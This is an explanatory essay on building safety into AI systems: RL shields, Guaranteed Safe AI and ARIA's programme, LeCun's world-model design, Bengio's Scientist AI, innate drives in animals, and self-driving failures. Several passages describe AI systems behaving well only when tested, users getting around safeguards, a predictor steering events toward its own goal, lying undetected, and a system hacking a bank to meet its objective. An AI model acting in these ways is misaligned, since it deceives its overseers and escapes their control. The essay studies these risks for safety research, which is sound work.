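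The game for the tank has 602 states, and computing the shield took less than a second. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that a shielded agent never breaks the rule if the environment behaves as the model allows. They also prove that the shield interferes as little as possible, since it blocks an action only if some behaviour allowed by the model could then lead to a violation.

Neither proof depends on how the agent learns, so designers know before training starts that the rule will hold for every random seed and reward function. None of the experiments on learned goals produced a forecast this certain, but the forecast from the proofs covers only the behaviour the rule describes.

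### Why a penalty is weaker

Designers can also discourage bad behaviour by subtracting points from the reward. Marra and colleagues note that such penalties permit trade-offs and do not guarantee that a system will comply in future. Suppose a shortcut past some lava saves time worth 2 points but carries a 1% risk of falling in. A penalty of 100 points makes the expected loss 1 point, so the agent takes the shortcut. A penalty of 1,000 points raises the expected loss to 10 points, so the agent goes the long way round. But it will still take an equally fast shortcut with a 0.1% risk, because the expected loss is again 1 point.

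Very large penalties can also make an agent less capable. In one test by Alshiekh and colleagues, a robot had to visit coloured areas of a grid in order, without hitting walls or staying on a bomb for more than two steps. An unshielded agent with large penalties never reached the maximum reward, but a shielded agent did. In a driving simulation, the unshielded car was still crashing into walls at the end of training, while the shielded car never crashed. Shielded agents did at least as well as unshielded ones in every test and usually learned faster.

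The shielded agents' perfect safety record matches the proof's prediction. The shields received exact information from the simulators, so these tests show that the method works when its assumptions hold, but not how often those assumptions hold elsewhere.

Newer tools can handle environments where no action is completely safe. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a test world with slippery ground beside lava. A program calculates the lowest achievable probability of ever entering the lava, and the designer sets a threshold for the shield. In another world, an adversary chases the agent, and the shield allows for the adversary's worst possible moves. A single command generates the model of either world, without the user having to write or inspect it. The command can do this because the simulator's code describes its world completely, whereas nobody has such a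 description of a street or a hospital.

### What the guarantee depends on

A shield can respond only to hazards it detects. Suppose a robot follows a perfect rule, but its camera misses one hazard in 10,000, independently each time, and every miss leads to a violation. The probability of at least one violation over 10,000 hazards is 1 − 0.9999^10,000, or about 63%. Reducing this to 1% would require a camera that misses only about one hazard in a million. Real errors are rarely independent. A camera that cannot recognise one kind of hazard will miss it every time, and a detector may have learned the wrong meaning for one of its symbols.

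The model of the environment can also be wrong. In the construction by Alshiekh and colleagues, the controller wins the game if the environment does something the model excludes, because the controller only has to work in environments that fit the model. So if a pipe bursts and the tank loses 5 litres a second, the guarantee no longer applies.

Some rules are also hard to write. "Keep the level below 100 litres" refers to something a sensor can measure, but nobody has a comparable formula for "do not manipulate the user". Marra and colleagues point out that software can affect the world by influencing people, and that reasoning over longer periods can greatly increase the computation a shield needs. A shield against manipulation may need to reason over such periods, because manipulation may take weeks and consist of messages that each look harmless.

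### The goal behind the shield

A shield limits an agent's actions but doesn't change its learned goal. The tank's shield would work equally well for an agent that had learned to waste energy. That agent could keep the water at whichever level between the limits uses the most energy, and the shield would never intervene.

Training with a shield may even leave an agent with more unsafe habits. When the shield replaces an action, the designers can score the agent's original choice in two ways. They can penalize it, which teaches the agent to avoid that choice but does not guarantee that it always will. Or they can give it the reward earned by the safe replacement, which gives the agent no reason to avoid the unsafe action. Alshiekh and colleagues conclude that the shield has to stay on after training in both cases. An agent could therefore obey the rule for years with a policy that would break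 it without the shield.

A record of blocked actions could help an auditor, because each entry is an unsafe action the agent would have taken. But if the agent was rewarded for the safe replacements, it may choose unsafe actions because they never reduce its reward. The auditor could then learn little about the agent's goal from the record.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending this kind of proof to AI systems in general, including very capable ones. The approach has three components, which the table compares with the parts of the water-tank shield.

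| Component | In the water tank | In a general AI system |
|---|---|---|
| World model | The possible rates of inflow and outflow | A mathematical description of how the system's actions affect the world, including what is uncertain |
| Safety specification | The tank never overflows or runs dry | A formal statement of which effects are acceptable, such as a limit on the risk of harming someone |
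| Verifier | The program that solves the game | A program that provides a checkable proof, or a bound on the probability of a violation |

The strongest guarantee is a proof that the system will always meet its specification, given the world model. A weaker one is an upper limit on the probability of a violation. The weakest is an estimate of that limit that becomes accurate as the verifier uses more computation. The world model has to cover every future effect that matters to the specification and should, where possible, allow for more dangers than exist. Dalrymple and colleagues also want society to decide how much risk is acceptable.

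They argue that testing alone cannot provide enough assurance. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. A system might also recognise when it is being tested and behave well only then. They compare AI with bridge-building, where about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but better engineering theory later cut the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade.

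One of their examples shows how much testing even a modest claim requires. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without needing help, they write, its failure rate is probably below one per million miles. But a car that fails once per million miles on average has a 37% chance of completing a million miles without a failure. A developer would need about three million miles without a failure to be 95% confident that the rate is below one per million. Even then, the result would apply only while conditions stayed the same, and they might not, since other drivers could become more aggressive once they were used to self-driving cars.

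### Can anyone build the world model?

The main objection is that a proof applies to a model of the world, and nobody can build one that is accurate enough. Dalrymple and colleagues propose using many models at once, or a model that deliberately allows everything that can really happen and more. If the system is safe under everything the model allows, it is also safe in the real world, even though the model is inaccurate.

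Too much caution makes the task impossible, though. Suppose the designers of the water tank were so unsure of the inflow that their model allowed up to 40 litres a second. Opening the valve for the required three seconds could then add 120 litres, which would be unsafe at any starting level. But if the valve stayed closed, the tank could run dry. Under this model, no controller could satisfy the rule, even if the real tank were easy to control. A useful guarantee therefore requires a model that is cautious but fairly precise, and such a model is much harder to provide for a system that deals with people.

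"Harm" and "cause" are also difficult to formalise, as Dalrymple and colleagues accept. They suggest using several specifications, or learning a probability distribution over them. Using several specifications protects against a flaw in any one of them, but not against a flaw they all share. Learning them from data brings back the problem of inferring what people want from data.

Redundancy can reduce perception errors. If two detectors each miss one hazard in 10,000 and their failures are independent, both miss only one hazard in 100 million. The probability of missing at least one of 10,000 hazards is therefore 63% with one detector and 0.01% with two. This calculation does not apply to two cameras in the same fog, because their failures are not independent.

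A proof about a large system can be hard to find but easy to check, which is one reply to the further objection that such proofs take too much work. Suppose engineers want to show that a neural network will keep a power grid stable. They look for a certificate, such as a measure of the grid's distance from its target state that shrinks at every step. If it shrinks from every possible state, the grid can never drift away, so a checker has to examine only single steps, not every possible future. An AI system can search for the measure, and nobody has to trust that system as long as the checker is reliable.

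### The UK's Safeguarded AI programme

The largest test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme designed by Dalrymple and run by ARIA, a British government research agency. The original plan, published in early 2024, was to demonstrate AI systems working under mathematical guarantees in areas where safety matters. The demonstrations were meant to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a "gatekeeper" that checks its actions.

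ARIA has since cancelled the part of the programme for developing the machine-learning skills needed for the gatekeeper. In an interview published as ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that general AI models had improved faster than he expected. He expected ordinary models to gain many of these skills soon, so paying a dedicated team to develop them no longer seemed worthwhile.

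The updated plan dates from May 2026. Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI* that the £18 million set aside for that work has gone to tools for mathematical modelling and proof. She also writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. One of Dalrymple's suggestions was a firewall, mathematically proven to work, that would protect the internet connections of power grids and water systems. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, Dalrymple is becoming a technical adviser and Ammann now directs the programme, which runs until the end of 2027. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists cybersecurity as open for new funding.

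This new focus avoids much of the hardest problem, which is modeling the world. A program's code already describes precisely what the program does, so a proof about software needs far less guesswork about the world than a proof about a hospital robot. Success would show that AI can make proofs much easier to produce, but not that anyone can model how an AI system affects people. A verified firewall could limit the damage done by a model with bad values, but it would not help anyone predict a model's values.

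Ammann also expects that as AI takes over the search for proofs, the main risk of error will move to the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to check. The programme is therefore developing tools to find hidden assumptions and cases the specification handles badly. It also plans to monitor systems in use and raise an alarm when observations do not fit the world model. Such a monitor would detect the water tank's burst pipe, but perhaps too late to keep the tank from running dry.

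### LeCun's fixed costs and learned world model

In a 2022 paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, the computer scientist Yann LeCun proposed building constraints into how a system plans. One part of the system estimates the current state of the world. A learned world model then predicts what would follow from a proposed series of actions, a cost module scores the predicted states, and the system looks for the actions with the lowest total cost.

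The cost module has two parts. The intrinsic cost is hard-coded, and training cannot change it. LeCun compares it to animals' innate drives, such as hunger and pain. The critic is a trained network that estimates how much intrinsic cost will follow later, because the system cannot simulate the whole future. In simplified form, the cost of a plan is

total cost = intrinsic cost during the plan + critic's estimate for the state at the end

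LeCun argues that such a system would be safe by design, because it can act only by minimising costs that its designers wrote, and those can include guardrails. This would be an advantage over an ordinary network, whose objectives nobody wrote down. But if the guardrails are added to the other costs, they work like penalties, and the planner can break one whenever that lowers the other costs enough. The planner would rule a behaviour out only if it rejected every plan that breaks the guardrail, however low the plan's total cost.

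The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes replied in 2023 that the design leaves the alignment problem unsolved. The critic is learned, so it may not match the fixed cost in new situations. Suppose a robot has always found its charger beside a blue door, and its critic has learned to expect low costs near blue doors. In a new building, walking to the charger has an intrinsic cost of 2. Walking to a nearby blue door with no charger has a cost of 1, but the flat battery will later add 10. If the critic predicts no further cost in either place, the robot compares 2 with 1 and wrongly goes to the door, even though its fixed cost is written correctly. The CoinRun critic made a similar mistake when it gave its highest estimates near the end wall.

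Byrnes also doubts that anyone knows how to write a fixed cost function that would make a system care about people. Code can easily refer to a battery's charge, but the system would represent a person's distress as a pattern somewhere in its learned world model, and designers would first have to find that pattern.

LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 and founded a company, AMI Labs, to develop world models. Better world models would improve an AI system's predictions and plans. Designers would still have to work out which objectives to write, and a more capable planner would be better at finding loopholes in badly written ones.

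### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) try to prevent harmful goals from forming. Their design, Scientist AI, centers on a system that makes predictions but does not choose actions. It may predict that a person will lie, or that an action will cause harm, without having a goal of its own. Bengio's nonprofit, LawZero, is developing the design and argues in *The Case for Scientist AI* that today's assistants learn to please their users, and so learn to choose answers for their effects.

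The design has three stages. The first turns the training data into statements that are either true or false. Measurements, the results of computations and proven theorems count as facts. Most other text becomes a record that somebody said something. For instance, a text saying that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward would become the statement that the Flat Earth Society claimed this in 2025. The claim becomes a hypothesis whose probability the system has to estimate.

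In the second stage, a neural network learns to approximate the Bayesian posterior, which is the probability of each statement given the data and some starting assumptions. If two theories start equally likely, and the data are four times as likely under the first, the first ends with a probability of 80%. The network's score depends only on how close it comes to these probabilities. Training must never reward or select a network for the effects its answers would have once people used them.

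In the third stage, a guardrail checks each answer before release. It uses the predictor to estimate the probability of a specified harm if the system gives the answer and if it gives none. It compares the two using log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability that the harm happens to the probability that it does not. An answer that raises the risk from 1% to 2% raises the log-odds by about 0.7. If the increase reaches a set limit, the system withholds the answer. A predictor that checks a separate AI agent's actions in this way acts as a shield with a learned model of the environment.

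### How a predictor could steer the world

Accuracy alone does not stop a predictor from influencing events. Bengio and colleagues describe a number that starts at 0 and moves up or down by 1 at each step. The predictor announces the probability that the number will go up, and any probability it announces between 25% and 75% becomes the actual probability. Every forecast in that range is therefore equally accurate, but a predictor with the goal of getting the number to 10 could announce 75% whenever the number was below 10 and 25% whenever it was above.

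Their formal requirement, consequence-invariance, is meant to exclude this. In this example, up and down are mirror images and nothing in the past favours either, so a predictor that meets the requirement must treat them symmetrically. If it announces a 75% chance of going up at 5, it must announce a 25% chance of going up at −5. But steering towards 10 requires announcing 75% at both positions, so the requirement rules it out.

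The protection is incomplete. The requirement allows steering towards 0, which is symmetrical because it means going down from 5 and up from −5. Bengio and colleagues prove that the exact Bayesian posterior meets the requirement, but a partly trained network probably will not. They therefore apply the requirement to the training process, which must not favour one of two mirror-image networks over the other. They acknowledge that this is hard to test from the outside.

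### What the theorem proves

The main theorem covers the imperfect networks that training actually produces. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if using it behind its guardrail would raise the log-odds of a specified harm by more than a set amount, compared with never answering. They group predictors into bands according to their training error. The theorem states that

probability that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*

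Here *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the weights are random. *C* is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share within a band. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million.

If developers knew both *C* and *R*, they could make a forecast from the recipe alone. The proof is short. The share of dangerous predictors in each band is at most *C* × *R*, so the share over all bands is too. Showing that *C* and *R* are small is harder, and Bengio and colleagues argue this informally but do not prove it. They accept that neither number can be calculated directly in practice.

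They argue that *R* is small because serious harm requires many coordinated errors. In their example, the predictor is the guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. To cause severe harm to 100 users, it might have to approve 100 dangerous replies to each. If 1% of predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

Bengio and colleagues offer this figure only as an illustration, and the theorem does not require independence. But without independence, the figure could be very different. If 1% of predictors misunderstood emotional dependence in the same way everywhere, that same 1% might make all 10,000 errors. The CoinRun agents' errors were correlated in this way, because one simple rule led them to ignore the coin in level after level.

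This is a counting argument, like the one that predicts scheming, but it reaches the opposite conclusion. It has the same weakness, since training can favour a rare kind of network. The conclusion therefore depends on *C*.

Bengio and colleagues expect *C* to be small because nothing in training rewards a predictor for causing harm. The CoinRun agents also learned to prefer the wall without being rewarded for it, but that preference didn't lower their reward during training. Scientist AI's training must include questions about harm, so each wrong estimate would increase the predictor's error. This should make dangerous predictors less likely if the training questions resemble those that matter in use.

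### Objections to Scientist AI

Bengio and colleagues discuss several objections themselves. The table gives the main ones.

| Objection | Reply | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| The system might influence the world to make its predictions come true | Training uses a fixed set of data and never rewards the effects of released answers | It is hard to confirm that a training process fully meets this requirement |
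| Some forecasts change what they predict, such as a published price forecast | A separate program looks for a forecast that stays correct after its release | There may be several such forecasts, or none |
| Most data record what people say, so the system may learn to repeat them | For each recorded claim, the system must also estimate whether the claim is true | Researchers still have to test this outside mathematics and science |
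| The system may know things that its answers do not reflect | It can give its reasons as statements, each with a probability that training checks for consistency | Knowledge that it cannot put into words may stay hidden |
| Nobody can calculate the exact posterior | Safety margins and withheld answers allow for errors | Nobody has yet measured how large the errors from limited computation are |

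The guardrail is also weak when small risks from many answers add up. Suppose it allows any answer that raises the log-odds of harm by less than 0.1. If the effects add together, 100 permitted answers could raise the risk from 1% to more than 99%. Bengio and colleagues must therefore also assume that even a perfect predictor's permitted answers would together stay within the overall limit. Developers would have to check this assumption for each use, and could give the system a total risk budget to divide among its answers.

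The theorem does not cover people who misuse an honest predictor, honest mistakes due to missing data, or agents built around the predictor. A forum post, *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, argues that the approach would have the same alignment failures as AI agents, and that the method for building it has practical and theoretical problems. The first concern is strongest if people use the predictor to build agents, because the agents' goals would then come from outside the predictor. The guardrail could still block the agents' harmful actions, but how well it does so depends on how accurately it estimates harm.

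The design is also incomplete, because Bengio and colleagues specify what the first stage must do to the data but don't provide a finished method for doing it. They suggest testing the safety argument by training many predictors and searching for dangerous ones with similar training errors. Finding many would mean that *R* could not be as small as the argument requires, but finding none would be hard to interpret, because dangerous predictors are supposed to be far rarer than outliers like the maze agent Agent-439.

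## Innate drives in animals and humans

Animals are the one working example of general learners with built-in machinery for values. A chick or a child learns most of what it knows, but its genes largely determine what it initially finds rewarding or painful. Experiments on young birds show how predictable the resulting preferences are and what happens to those preferences in unusual surroundings.

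### How a chick finds its mother

In filial imprinting, chicks, ducklings and goslings learn soon after hatching to recognise one particular thing, normally their mother, and stay close to it. Researchers can measure this preference by offering the bird two objects and recording which one it approaches, a method similar to the one used to measure the maze agents' goals.

Chicks have some preferences before they have seen anything. Vallortigara, Regolin and Marconato (2005), in *Visually Inexperienced Chicks Exhibit Spontaneous Preference for Biological Motion Patterns*, hatched chicks in darkness and then showed them animations made only of moving points of light. The chicks preferred points that moved like a living animal, even when that animal was a cat. Chicks are also drawn to certain shapes. McCabe (2019), in *Visual Imprinting in Birds*, reviews experiments in which researchers took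 apart a stuffed jungle fowl, which resembles the chicken's wild ancestor, and showed chicks the pieces in various positions. The head and neck mattered most, and later work narrowed this down to the arrangement of the eyes and mouth. Feathers alone are not enough, since chicks in tests described in *The Evolution of Social Orienting* (2011) preferred an intact stuffed hen to a box covered with cut-up pieces of a hen's pelt.

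These preferences are crude, but they steer learning towards something specific. *Imprintability of Newly Hatched Domestic Chicks on an Artificial Object* (2022) describes a chick that at first approached an artificial object only while it moved and made a sound, but later in training approached the object even when it was still. The inborn attraction and the learned preference seem to depend on partly separate brain circuits. According to McCabe, damage to one region of the forebrain eliminated learned preferences for a coloured box or cylinder but only reduced the preference for a stuffed fowl.

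### Same experience, different preferences

Lemaire, Rucco and colleagues (2021), in *Stability and individual variability of social attachment in imprinting*, tested how consistent learned preferences are. They kept each of 128 chicks alone for six days in a box with a screen at each end. At first, the screens showed only one moving object, either a blue cube or a green hourglass. Earlier studies had found that chicks respond more strongly to blue than to green, so the cube matched an inborn preference. Some chicks then saw a pink cylinder for two days. In the final test, most groups chose between the cube and the hourglass, while a camera tracked where each chick spent its time.

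| First object | Time with it | Chicks preferring it | No clear preference | Chicks preferring the other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue cube | 1 day | 10 | 5 | 1 |
| Green hourglass | 1 day | 7 | 6 | 3 |
| Blue cube | 3 days | 14 | 2 | 0 |
| Green hourglass | 3 days | 10 | 4 | 2 |
| Blue cube | 1 day, then 2 days of pink | 17 | 0 | 0 |
| Green hourglass | 1 day, then 2 days of pink | 2 | 6 | 8 |

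The chicks had spent more than 90% of their time near the first object while it was the only one displayed, so the differences are not due to some groups ignoring it. After three days of exposure, the variance in preferences was about three times as high among chicks that had seen green (381) as among those that had seen blue (130). This variance is roughly what "spread" means for AI systems, except that the chicks also differed in their genes. The difference between the two groups suggests that values vary less when experience and inborn preference agree.

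The evidence for this is modest. The difference in variance was statistically significant in only one of the four experiments, and the two objects differed in shape as well as colour. The perfect score in the table comes from only 17 chicks. Even if 16% of such chicks did not prefer the cube, there would be about a 5% chance that all 17 in a group did.

The results also show that a forecaster has to know the inborn preference, the experience and the relative strength of the two. After three days of exposure, the rule "a chick prefers what it saw first" is right for 24 of 32 chicks. For the chicks that saw the pink cylinder in between, it is right for only 19 of 33, while the rule "a chick prefers blue" is right for 25.

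Other evidence supports the same conclusion. In *The power of innate* (2022), chicks that had received weak training with a box preferred it strongly ten minutes later, but less so after a day. Their preference for a stuffed fowl started weaker but did not fade. Genes also add variation. Versace and colleagues (2017) found in *Newborn chicks show inherited variability in early social predispositions for hen-like stimuli* that three breeds shared a preference for a stuffed hen over a scrambled one during their first five minutes of visual experience, and then diverged.

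### When an inborn template misfires

A chick that follows a blue cube fails in much the same way as a CoinRun agent that runs to the wall. The chick can still walk and follow well, but it follows the wrong object. Its inborn preferences usually lead it to its mother only because the large moving thing beside a newly hatched chick in nature is nearly always a hen.

An animal with an inborn template can respond more strongly to an artificial object, called a "supernormal stimulus", than to the real thing. Herring gull chicks beg for food by pecking at the red spot on a parent's bill. In experiments published in 1950, the biologists Niko Tinbergen and A. C. Perdeck found that the chicks pecked more at a thin red rod with white bands than at a realistic model of a gull's head. The rod exaggerated a few features of the bill but otherwise did not resemble a parent.

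The same template works well in a gull colony. *Lasting benefits of embryonic eavesdropping on parent-parent communication* notes that among yellow-legged gulls, the number of times a chick pecks is highly correlated with how often its parents feed it. Colonies contain no striped red rods, so preferring them does a chick no harm, and natural selection cannot act against the preference.

It is hard to predict which exaggerated stimuli will work. *Supernormal Stimulus Begging Calls of Brood‐Parasitic Nestlings Depress the Parental Care* (2025) reports that researchers played the begging calls of cuckoo nestlings to barn swallows, which cuckoos rarely use as hosts. The researchers expected the swallows to bring more food. The calls had no such effect, and male swallows fed their young less often.

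### Byrnes's steering system

Steven Byrnes, who criticised LeCun's fixed-cost design, thinks the human brain also relies on fixed signals to train a learning system. *Two subsystems* (Byrnes, 2026) divides the brain into two parts. The learning subsystem makes up more than 90% of the brain's volume and includes the cortex. Its output is useless at first, like that of a network with random weights. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains circuits that the genes specify. It triggers some reactions directly and trains the learning subsystem by sending it rewards and corrections. In Byrnes's deliberately simplified example, humans and squirrels have similar learning algorithms, but a human's brainstem rewards social status and a squirrel's rewards burying nuts.

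The visual cortex and the brainstem each need their own way to process visual input. A mouse, for example, runs from an expanding dark blob overhead, which is often a bird of prey. Genes can wire this reaction to a simpler detector in the brainstem, but not to the visual cortex, because the neurons that will come to represent the blob there are not fixed in advance.

Byrnes's *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* (2025) sketches how imprinting might work on this account:

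1. Between 13 and 16 hours after a gosling hatches, a crude detector in its steering subsystem looks for anything roughly like a mother. Boots and boxes can pass.
2. When the detector finds something, it trains a part of the learning subsystem to give a high "mother" score to whatever the gosling is seeing.
3. After this period, the training signal stops for good and the learned score no longer changes.
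4. The steering subsystem rewards the gosling for being near the thing with the high score, and for planning to get near it.

The learned part can distinguish one goose from another, which the crude detector cannot do. Byrnes offers this as a plausible sketch and says he has not read the literature deeply. The experiments by Lemaire and colleagues fit the third step poorly, at least for chicks. In one experiment, 31 chicks chose between the object from their first day and the pink cylinder from the next two days. Three clearly preferred the first object, 10 preferred the cylinder and 18 had no clear preference. Later experience can therefore weaken or replace an early attachment, which makes attachments harder to predict.

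Freezing a learned value also has a drawback. A reader of Byrnes's essay pointed out that the learning subsystem keeps changing how it represents the world, so a detector that stops learning will gradually become less accurate. Parents also keep loving a child whose appearance changes completely.

Byrnes draws a pessimistic conclusion for AI. He sorts the drives that designers could build into a brain-like system by how likely designers are to include them.

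| Type of drive | Example | What Byrnes expects |
|---|---|---|
| Needed for general intelligence | Curiosity | Developers will include it |
| Other human drives | Sympathy, guilt, a sense of fairness | Developers will leave it out unless someone discovers how it works and persuades them to add it |
| Unlike anything in animals | Increasing a company's bank balance | Developers will include it by default |

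He argues that sympathy is not necessary for intelligence, because some highly capable people seem to lack the usual social instincts. Developers competing on capability would therefore have little reason to work out how to build sympathy into their systems. A drive to increase a bank balance would be easy to write and would work at first, but it would fail badly once the system could borrow money or hack the bank.

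Byrnes's doubt about writing a cost function that makes a system care about people also applies to reward functions. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025), he points out that a penalty for lying is a penalty for getting caught, since an undetected lie never triggers it. He still sees grounds for research because human social instincts appear to be what he calls an existence proof that suitable reward functions are possible. The people he cites to show that intelligence does not require sympathy are also evidence that the human reward function does not always work. Byrnes also acknowledges that neuroscientists disagree about whether the brain uses reinforcement learning at all.

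### Can genes specify a complex value?

The AI researcher Alex Turner doubts that evolution wrote complex values into the brain. In *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022), he starts with the problem of building an AI that values trees. The designers cannot know before training where in the network the AI's concept of a tree will form, and the same is true of the concept of a person's distress in LeCun's design.

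Genes face the same obstacle because people learn the concept of death during their lives, and it probably forms in somewhat different places in different brains. Genes therefore cannot specify a circuit that fires when, and only when, a person thinks about death. They also could not rely on each concept forming in roughly the same place relative to others. The brains of people born blind are organised very differently, which would disable any circuit that depended on the concept "person" being in its usual place, yet blind people care about others as much as anyone.

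Turner concludes that genes specify fairly simple machinery, such as a cute-face detector connected to the eyes, and that complex values develop from it through learning. He estimates about a 3% chance that genes directly access several of the more interesting mental events.

Commenters on Turner's essay raised two main objections. One described imprinting as a general solution, in which a simple inborn circuit only has to roughly pick out the right learned concept at one stage of development. Turner replied that imprinting relies on things the senses detect directly, and that he could not think of a comparable cue for an abstract concept such as being cheated. Another argued that evolution built circuits for hunger and danger long before the cortex, and that the cortex learns partly by predicting their signals, so its concepts are connected to these circuits from the start. Turner agreed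 that his essay should have discussed this, but he knew of no evidence that this connection gives genes access to abstract concepts.

Byrnes accepts much of Turner's argument. He also thinks it implausible that genes wire fear to the particular neurons that represent death, and he doubts that people have an inborn fear of death at all. But he argues that genes could reach a learned concept indirectly, through the learning process. Suppose a person's brain has learned to send a "cringe" signal when something is about to hit their stomach. Seeing someone else take a punch activates some of the same learned representation, so a weaker cringe signal reaches the steering subsystem. Genes could attach a reaction to that signal without locating the concept of another person's pain. The reaction could be sympathy or pleasure at a rival's suffering. Byrnes says this hypothesis needs experimental data.

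Byrnes guesses that the brain's innate reward circuitry would take thousands of lines of code to describe, while everything an adult wants would take millions or billions. Still, upbringing doesn't decide everything. *The heritability of human values* (2022), a critique of the theory that Turner and Quintin Pope developed from this argument, points out that genes account for more of the differences in people's behaviour as they grow older. Byrnes finds this unsurprising, since people may need years to come across the ideas and ways of life that suit their innate rewards. If so, innate rewards predict an adult's values better than a child's, provided the adult has had a wide choice of experiences.

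### How far the comparison extends to AI

Animals show that crude built-in signals, combined with rich learning, can produce consistent values in a familiar environment. Tooby, Cosmides and Barrett (2003) explain in *The Second Law of Thermodynamics Is the First Law of Psychology* that the environment matters because organisms inherit stable surroundings as well as genes, and natural selection fits the two together over many generations. A chick inherits a liking for faces and also, in effect, a hen to look at. With the same liking but no hen, it would follow whatever it was shown on a screen.

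Similarly, human values may be consistent because human childhoods have so much in common. A commenter on Turner's essay cites a 1960s study that tested people from 16 societies on the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads make two equal lines look unequal. American undergraduates judged the lines equal only when one was about a fifth longer than the other. San foragers in the Kalahari did not see the illusion. If surroundings can change how long a line looks, shared surroundings may also account for some of the agreement in what people value. An AI system with human-like drives but a very different training history might not share those values.

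Evolution also had far more attempts than any developer will have, and a species can survive even if a few chicks follow something other than their mothers. But a developer may run millions of copies of a single trained model, and if that model has the wrong values, so does every copy. Natural selection removed drives that led to bad outcomes, but developers cannot safely use trial and error to find out which drives make a very powerful system dangerous.

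The most practical obstacle is that nobody has described the human mechanism in enough detail to copy it. H²RL's designers could write rules for climbing in *Kangaroo* because they knew what the player should do and could read the player's position. To build in sympathy, a designer would need to know which signals the brainstem uses to detect another person's feelings and how it turns them into rewards. The designer would also have to consider that a capable AI could create its own artificial triggers for those rewards, like the red rods that gull chicks respond to but cannot make.

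## The road record of rule-based and learned driving systems

Self-driving cars are the main setting where designs with a lot of built-in structure and designs with very little both operate in public. Regulators investigate failures and publish some of their findings, so the two kinds of design can be compared on how far outsiders can trace a failure to its cause.

### Modular and end-to-end driving

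A modular system divides driving into stages. Perception turns sensor readings into a list of objects, such as a cyclist 20 metres ahead. Prediction estimates where each object will go. Planning then picks a path, and explicit rules can limit the choice, such as no entering a junction on red. Most of these stages contain neural networks, but engineers decide what passes between them. After a crash, they can look up whether the system detected the cyclist and where it predicted the cyclist would go.

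An end-to-end system uses one network to turn camera images into steering and speed. It learns mostly from recordings of human driving, so engineers don't have to write a rule for every situation. But it has no separate stage they could inspect to find out why the car crossed a red light. The two designs differ in much the same way as SCoBots and Atari agents that see only pixels.

Tesla moved to the end-to-end design in 2024. According to its release notes for version 12 of Full Self-Driving (FSD), a single network replaced more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code for city streets. FSD in customers' cars still needs a driver to supervise it. According to *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), Tesla began a commercial service in Austin on September 3, 2026 with the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals.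 The British company Wayve develops end-to-end software for carmakers, and Nissan announced in 2025 that it would use this software in cars from its 2027 financial year.

The Israeli supplier Mobileye keeps the stages of its driving system separate. It also develops one perception system based on cameras and another based on radar and lidar, which measures distance with lasers, so that each can catch the other's mistakes.

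Waymo runs the largest US robotaxi service, and its design falls between rule-based and learned. In December 2025 it described a large learned model that can be trained end to end but still produces a list of objects and road features for other software to check. No large fleet runs on hand-written rules alone, so the road record is a comparison of systems with more and less built-in structure.

### Mobileye's rule for following distance

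Mobileye engineers published Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of explicit driving rules, in 2017. It turns ideas such as "don't hit the car in front" into formulas. If the planner proposes a move that would break one, the car has to respond in a prescribed way, such as braking, so RSS can act as a safety check on any planner.

The rule for following another car assumes the worst. The car in front brakes as hard as it can. The car behind speeds up throughout its reaction time and then brakes only moderately. The smallest safe gap is

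*d* = *vρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v* + *aρ*)² / 2*b* − *u*² / 2*B*

Here *v* is the speed of the car behind and *u* is the speed of the car in front. The rear car's reaction time is *ρ*, and *a* is its maximum acceleration during that time. The rear car brakes at a rate of at least *b*, and the front car at no more than *B*. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers while reacting, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the front car's braking distance. If the result is negative, any gap is safe.

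Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with *ρ* = 0.5 seconds, *a* = 2, *b* = 4 and *B* = 8 metres per second squared. The rear car covers 10.25 metres while reacting and 55.1 metres while braking, and the front car needs 25 metres to stop. The smallest safe gap is therefore about 40 metres.

Anyone can check this calculation before the car drives, but the result depends heavily on the inputs. If the designers assume that the rear car will brake at 6 instead of 4, the gap falls to 22 metres. If perception overestimates the front car's speed by 10%, the formula gives 35 metres, which is 5 too few. If the front car hits a parked lorry and stops dead, the assumption about *B* fails, and the rear car would have needed 65 metres.

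The rule also covers only collisions with the car in front. Even a car that kept a safe distance from everything could illegally pass a stopped school bus.

### Cruise: a sensible rule and a misread collision

On October 2, 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked but still hit her. After stopping, it tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 miles per hour.

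The engineering firm Exponent reconstructed the events from the car's data, and Cruise published its report in January 2024. The software had registered a collision but misclassified it as a side impact, for which its programmed response was to pull over, out of the way of traffic. If the software had classified it as a frontal collision with a pedestrian, the car would have stayed where it was. The woman's legs were visible to one of the side cameras throughout, but the software did not track them. The car stopped because one wheel was turning at an unexpected speed, which the software classified as a mechanical fault.

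It is reasonable for a car to pull over after a minor side impact and to stop after hitting a person, but the system misjudged which had happened. An auditor who had read the rules beforehand would have found little to object to. The same is true of the self-driving car that reports a pedestrian as a red light.

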